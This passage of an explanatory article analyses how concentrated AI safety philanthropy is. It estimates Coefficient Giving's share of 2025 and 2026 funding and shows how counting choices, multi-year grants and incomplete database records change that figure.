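The coder should also give the date of the records and a sentence for other people to quote that states what was counted. For these figures, it could be "Coefficient Giving directed about 72% of the $568 million that nine donors gave to AI safety in 2025, including field-building but not ethics or general biosecurity, according to records from October and November 2026." Anyone who shortens this to "72% of AI safety funding" will at least have seen what the percentage covers.

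### What 2026 may change

Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its share will probably still fall, to 54% by the *Bulletin*'s estimates for 2026.

Nearly all of the fall in Coefficient Giving's share comes from donors with no entry in the 2025 table. Among donors with figures for both years, its share goes from 73% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, counting the Transformative AI Fund as the Long-Term Future Fund's successor. The rest of the drop comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and the GTR AI Safety Fund, a grant programme that a German foundation launched in September 2026. Astralis and the German foundation both made grants before 2026, so part of the apparent change comes from their missing 2025 figures.

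The 2026 estimates are also plans, and some are doubtful. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes and, according to Impactpool, includes investments. If each gives half its figure to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 59%.

Counting only one year of each of three multi-year grants lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 51%. Redwood Research's award of more than $70 million covers two years, Epoch AI's $68 million covers three, and Kairos's $50 million covers two. The share could fall further because Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution may also cover several years.

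Dustin Moskovitz now also funds the field through other routes. He is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting that $34 million with Coefficient Giving's money raises the combined share to 56%. This is the right way to measure how much funding depends on one family's fortune, after removing whatever Coefficient Giving directs for other donors. The $34 million should stay with the funds that selected the projects if the aim is to measure how many grants one organisation chooses.

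Calculating a share for 2026 from the public database before it is up to date will give a very different answer. By mid-October, the database listed $286.9 million so far that year from Coefficient Giving's two funds. Comparing that with the other donors' full-year plans would put the share of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, at 25%.
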